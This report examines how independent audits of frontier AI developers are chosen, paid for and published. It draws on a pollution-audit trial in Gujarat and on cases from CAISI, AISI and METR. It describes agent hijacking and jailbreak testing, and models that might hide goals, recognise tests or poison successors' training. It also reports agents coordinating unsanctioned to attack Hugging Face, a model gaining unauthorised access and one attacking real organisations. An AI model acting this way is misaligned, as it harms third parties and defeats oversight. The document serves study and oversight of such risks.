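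In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Its narrow scope would have been a problem even if employers had neither chosen nor paid the auditors.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on how these arrangements affect AI audits. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have had to submit a yearly outside audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Under apparently strict rules, auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for false reporting and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

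For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees (about $480), from the plant | 45,000 rupees (about $900), from a central pool |
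| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for more accurate auditors, in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The old fee was usually too low to cover the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of dust readings as just under the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range.

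Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the change of system and not from better auditors. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' dust readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to a later research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, the regulator cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in 2015.

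### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, though their later summary is more optimistic. Gujarat's auditors competed on price to sell a document that the regulator barely reviewed. Many of today's AI auditors are research groups that want to find problems. But this could change once laws and accords require many companies to get regular audits, since a company that only needs the paperwork will look for a cheap and lenient auditor.

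Random assignment needs plenty of auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and they offered to do more audits than the new system needed. AI has too few qualified people, and their skills differ. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Random assignment could pick auditors with the wrong expertise, such as virologists to inspect training logs. An outside body could instead choose from a shortlist of auditors qualified for the question. That would keep much of the benefit of random assignment, provided the developer could reject a choice only by showing a real conflict of interest.

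Checking the auditor's work is also harder in AI than in pollution auditing. Gujarat's engineers measured the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days later. A second AI team could rerun a fifth of the first team's tests if the developer kept the checkpoint and gave the team access. But two honest teams may disagree about whether training encouraged a model to deceive people, and no measurement settles that question. Paying auditors more when they agree with each other would give them a reason to avoid unusual conclusions.

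In Gujarat, a plant that submitted no audit risked closure. Unless a law requires it to cooperate, an AI developer can refuse an auditor it didn't choose, leaving the auditor with little more than the public product to examine.

The trial tested all the changes as one package, so it can't show how much each achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe its auditor if the fee were higher but nobody checked the audits. Auditors known for leniency would still win business if their work were checked but they weren't randomly assigned. A common fund for AI audits that let each developer choose its own auditor would therefore omit part of the reform that worked in Gujarat.

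### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. It has promised never to make payment depend on the results, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor may still hope that OpenAI will hire them again.

The terms on publication are much tighter. Assessors need OpenAI's written approval to publish research, which must be non-commercial. Confidentiality covers an unreleased model's outputs, anything the assessor creates from them and the terms of the contract, so assessors can't freely tell readers what they agreed to. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clauses set no deadline for approval and don't limit its reasons for refusing.

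One excerpt is less restrictive. It ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish results from the public version of a model without approval. Suppose an auditor working under that clause finds that an early checkpoint of Heron lied about its test results and that the released version does not. The auditor could immediately publish the reassuring finding about the released version, but would need OpenAI's permission to publish the worrying finding about the checkpoint.

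### Cash, credits and donations

Some auditors charge no fees. Donations fund METR, and the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations. METR does accept free access to models and credits for using them. AVERI, the nonprofit that audited Gemini in the enclave pilot, also refuses cash from the companies but accepts model credits.

Credits are less tempting than cash because an auditor can't pay salaries with them. But large investigations need many credits, and METR also uses the ones it gets from companies for research and engineering, so a developer that withdrew them could disrupt its other work as well as an audit. Developers could reduce the pressure on auditors by granting credits for a fixed period and giving up the right to cancel them.

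Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. An auditor whose donors share that worry might feel some pressure to find danger, just as one paid by a developer might feel pressure to find its systems safe. METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove, which helps, but using several auditors with different backers would be better protection.

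### Paying without choosing

Donations may not cover yearly audits of every large developer. Under pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund pays the auditors. A simpler rule would make the audited company pay but let someone else choose the auditor and set the fee. Either arrangement can keep auditors from needing to write a favourable report to win next year's contract, provided the company has no say in who gets the work.

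An industry body could run such a fund. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about creating such a body to test advanced models before release. The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organization like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But if the developers controlled the new body, they would still be choosing their own auditors, only jointly, and they might all prefer lenient ones. People with no stake in the companies should appoint the auditors.

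Governments could choose the auditors or do the audits themselves, but they aren't neutral either. An administration might want good news about a company it favours or bad news about one it dislikes. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

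Auditors can grow fond of the people they audit, whatever the funding rules. Chiodo points out that embedded auditors get a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, a retired law professor also quoted by Krywko, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help, although each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

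### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

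Both measures would have drawbacks. Staff are less likely to speak openly in front of a minder. A ban on working inside two companies at once would make evaluators more dependent on a single company and could make it harder to compare companies. METR drew on private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered a single month.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the sources, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve new firms' reports while they learn how its models work. That reason isn't persuasive, because a right to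 comment on drafts would be enough to catch a new firm's mistakes.

OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts. The practice it described is less restrictive than the approval clause in its published contract excerpts.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its work there. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR's six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a veto, which was correct, but Anthropic kept the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the key evidence from METR's November report, saying the cuts were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts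 and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same terms, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The right to redact therefore didn't stop METR from disagreeing publicly, though outsiders can't see all the evidence for its view.

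### Which secrets deserve protection

Suppose an auditor's draft report on Heron contains four sensitive passages.

| Passage | Whom secrecy would protect | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt that defeats Heron's filters | The public | Remove it |
| How often the filters fail | Mainly the company's reputation | Publish it, if necessary after a short delay for repairs |
| A training method that halves computing costs | The company's lead over its rivals | Remove it, unless a finding about risk depends on it |
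| The fact that managers knew about the failure before release | The company's reputation | Publish it |

Readers need the failure rate to judge Heron's safety, but they don't need the prompt, so they lose little if it is removed. The failure rate might also encourage a criminal, who could learn much the same by trying a few jailbreaks.

Trade secrets are the difficult case because they can also be evidence of risk. METR was assessing how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and the details that would show this could also help a competitor. Anthropic can argue that helping rivals move faster would be dangerous. That may be true, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same.

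Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Some right to redact is justified, because companies would show far less to an auditor with no duty of confidentiality, though Chiodo thinks that reserving any such right defeats the purpose. The weakness of the promise is that Anthropic judges its own motives, and an embarrassing fact about how a company trains its models is often also proprietary. A neutral person with access to the full report should settle disputed redactions. Commercial redactions should also expire, because old training details are worth less to a rival. In one of OpenAI's contract excerpts, ordinary confidentiality expires after two years.

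Until then, readers depend on what auditors disclose about the cuts. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, its employee Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed, including some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. Readers lose little from such cuts. When a company removes most of the best evidence, as Anthropic did in November, readers have to rely on the auditor's judgement, so who chose and paid the auditor matters much more. A heavily redacted report from METR therefore deserves more trust than an equally redacted one from Accenture.

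## What outside audits add to internal testing

Even a fully independent audit is of little use if the developer's own staff would have found the same things. An audit has added something if the auditors find a flaw that the staff missed, overturn one of the company's conclusions, or cause the company to change a release. An audit that only agrees with the company is less useful, though it gives readers more to rely on than the company's word.

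### Why the record is selective

Any claim about what an audit prevented is partly a guess, because nobody releases the same model both with and without an audit. If outsiders find a hole in Heron's filters in May, the company's own testers might otherwise have found it in June, or a criminal in July.

Developers also control much of what the public reads about outside audits. OpenAI approves what its assessors publish about unreleased models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but readers can't tell how many reviews developers veto.

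METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of particular models since March 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer, including every evaluation of an American model. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

A company has more reason to approve an account of a flaw it has already fixed than of one it can't fix. The public record therefore probably overstates how often audits lead to repairs and omits some of the worst flaws auditors have found.

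A list of auditors' findings can also leave out some of an audit's benefits. Anthropic found the fourth of its hacking incidents while collecting transcripts for METR. The company's first search had overlooked it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search relied on an AI agent and missed a whole set of transcripts from tests with internet access. METR didn't discover the incident, but Anthropic might not have found it without METR's investigation.

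### Attacks on OpenAI's safeguards

The clearest successes come from Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that attacked OpenAI's safeguards in 2025. The table compares their work with METR's main investigations.

| Case | Access | Effort | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Early access, then the released product | One team of cybersecurity and AI specialists | OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day |
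| AISI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models, the safety monitors' reasoning | May to August, with roughly weekly meetings | Product fixes and retrained classifiers |
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, written answers | A month from report to review | Anthropic drafted a revised report |
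| METR on AI agents inside four companies, 2026 | Internal models with visible reasoning, non-public records | February to March | A private report to each company and one public report |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, 2026 | Internal data and staff | 11 weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff, about 15 interviews | A public estimate, with most of the best evidence removed |

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the first two cases. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. At first it thought other parts of OpenAI's design would prevent attackers from using them. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that take over somebody's AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and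 impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

This is one of the best publicly documented examples of outsiders finding something insiders had missed. The flaws were in a released product, and finding a way to exploit them took skill in both ordinary computer security and language models.

AISI searched for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI let AISI switch off individual safeguards and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some described errors in OpenAI's product configuration that let dangerous material in or out unfiltered. Testing a classifier by itself would not have exposed those errors.

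By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal attacks, but developing one now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

OpenAI wrote this account and had reason to make the partnership look productive. Its own staff and other outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards, so they might have found some of the same problems without AISI. But the fixes were specific, and AISI's work clearly changed the products. OpenAI mentions no delay to either release.

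### When two rivals tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off. Both companies published their results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions on a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of the questions and made more mistakes.

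A rival has the skill and equipment that many auditors lack, but it gains when its competitor looks bad. In this case each company published something unflattering about its own models, which makes the results more believable. The exercise was useful mainly because it showed each company how its models did on tests that its own staff had not designed. It couldn't change the original releases, since the models were already on the market.

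### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR instead reviews whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. In its first report on sabotage risk, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take actions on their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR accepted that conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An internal Anthropic team also reviewed the report. Anthropic largely agreed with both reviews, but published without settling every dispute because it thought the subject was urgent.

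In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had considered eight ways sabotage could lead to disaster, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on five and mostly agreed on the other three, but it had two major objections to Anthropic's argument.

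METR's first criticism was that Anthropic put too much weight on its tests of Opus 4.6's motives. The model might have recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such an assessment.

METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could *not* do. The company relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

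Private correspondence with Anthropic sometimes made METR less critical. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had given those a basic check by hand. Because of this and other details, METR downgraded one of its objections from significant to minor.

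Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was good at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, but it told METR that the experiments had faults and the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR (2026) expected the public report to change to resemble a revised version that Anthropic had sent METR on 3 March. The record doesn't show how many of those changes METR caused.

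METR was more critical of a second report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion with only Anthropic's original evidence, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

An outsider can easily catch a miscount in a survey, which makes it embarrassing for a company to have missed. But finding one is much less significant than discovering that a model is dangerous. METR corrected the argument in these reviews without overturning its conclusion.

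### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

METR came closer to overturning a conclusion when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report and thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. Anthropic publicly described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling, while privately it gave a central estimate just below 2x and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x.

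The public sentence was defensible, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. Only someone who could read both versions would have noticed the difference.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR then made its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

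The result partly confirmed what the companies had already said. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that it was no surprise and that six weeks earlier the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. But he also notes that many people, including METR's own team, had expected less. An outsider who reaches the same conclusion as a company after eleven weeks with the data can persuade people who would hear the company's own claim as marketing.

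### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Tests of public products would have revealed little about these agents. METR organised its findings around what harm the agents could do (means), why they might try (motive), and whether anyone would stop them (opportunity).

The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing. No single developer could have reached this conclusion about all four companies, since each knows in detail only what happens on its own systems.

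Each company received a private report, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* quotes METR as saying that the companies could then approve the use of their non-public evidence. Readers can't tell how much the evidence left out would strengthen or weaken the case.

The warning became more credible in July, when OpenAI's agents organised themselves on an unsanctioned message board and attacked Hugging Face. The incident differed somewhat from the danger METR had described, because OpenAI had started those agents itself as part of a test. But it shows that agents could coordinate in ways their developer hadn't intended, and suggests that OpenAI had not fixed every such weakness in time, despite the May report.

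### Later tests in 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a useful result from outside testing by AISI. In simulated hacking exercises, a clearer ban on using the internet almost ended Astra's attacks on outside targets. Companies that use such agents can apply this finding immediately by writing clearer instructions.

During its July test of Claude Mythos 5, AISI accidentally discovered more serious behaviour when the model tried to attack real people and organisations. Anthropic investigated only after AISI reported the attempts. Outsiders therefore found this flaw, but they did so by letting the model target people and organisations that had no part in the test.

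### What audits repeated or missed

Some outside work has been too brief to add much. Outsiders had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the company's report can notice a bad argument in it, but they can't check evidence the company omitted.

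Other audits depended on the company's word for important information. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an AI system read the model's reasoning and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The system also found many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. This is a sensible way to use insiders' knowledge, but a false answer could have misled METR.

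Opus 4.6 is the most instructive case of an incident that both the company and an outside reviewer missed. In its March review, METR wrote that it would have been less confident about the model's safety if the public had not already been using it for weeks without major incidents. In January, an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a hacking test, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR's statement about public use was still accurate, and the incident might not have changed its conclusion. But neither Anthropic nor METR could consider the incident in their reports, because nobody had searched the right records.

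The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report. An outsider attacking the public product would presumably have found the filters running and had no reason to suspect a problem with contractors' chats. To find the gap, the outsider would have needed a list of every way people accessed the models and evidence of which filters ran on each.

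GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the Hugging Face attack within weeks of METR's pre-release evaluation, so a company should not treat such a test as clearance for large groups of agents.

### Who is better placed to do what

Insiders can test every checkpoint, watch a training run day by day and search records on a scale that no outside auditor could match. When Anthropic searched for further hacking incidents, it had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Insiders also know which systems exist, so they can look for problems in systems that outsiders have never heard of.

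Outsiders can bring knowledge the company doesn't have. The Frontier Model Forum thinks they may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the necessary data or experts. A government virologist might know which of Heron's answers would solve a real problem for a weapons programme, but be unable to tell the company's staff why.

Outside auditors can also compare companies. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer, a drop that Anthropic's scores alone would not have shown. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models.

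A model may behave slightly differently with outside testers than with its developer's staff. Krywko describes research by Transluce in which models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but a developer whose staff do all the testing could get a somewhat flattering picture of its model.

Outside auditors have no stake in the answer, which matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's staff and METR both knew that few people had answered the employee survey, but METR was more willing to say that a survey that small couldn't support the conclusion.

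Outside auditors still need help from the developer's staff. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer can explain in ten minutes which of Heron's logs are incomplete, while an auditor working alone might need a week to find out.

### Whether outside assessment can replace internal testing

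The Frontier Model Forum claims that outside assessments complement a company's own safety processes but do not replace them. Its members are developers, so they benefit if outside assessment remains optional, but the evidence supports this limited claim. An auditor who visits for eleven weeks can't catch a fault that appears in the twelfth week. If Heron's developer dismissed its own testers because METR was coming, Heron would almost certainly become less safe.

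The Forum names three purposes for outside assessment, and a company can meet some of them itself more easily than others. Outsiders can supply expertise or extra staff, which a company could also get by hiring. They can test a safety claim with different methods, as AISI and CAISI did, though internal teams can do some of this by attacking each other's work. They can also confirm that the company's evidence supports its conclusions. An internal review can improve the company's argument, as Anthropic's own reviewers tried to do, but it can't give much reassurance to a reader who doubts the company. The Forum says only that outside assessment is no replacement for internal testing, but for this reason the reverse is also true.

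Auditors can only confirm a claim that could turn out to be false. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly check. METR similarly complained that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion about Opus 4.6.

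She is right about claims such as "the risk is very low", but auditors can check plenty of narrower factual claims in the meantime. They can check whether Heron's filters run on every route to the model and whether the company counted its survey answers correctly. For the broader claims, the developer could write down before the tests which results would change its mind, and an auditor could then check whether those results had occurred.
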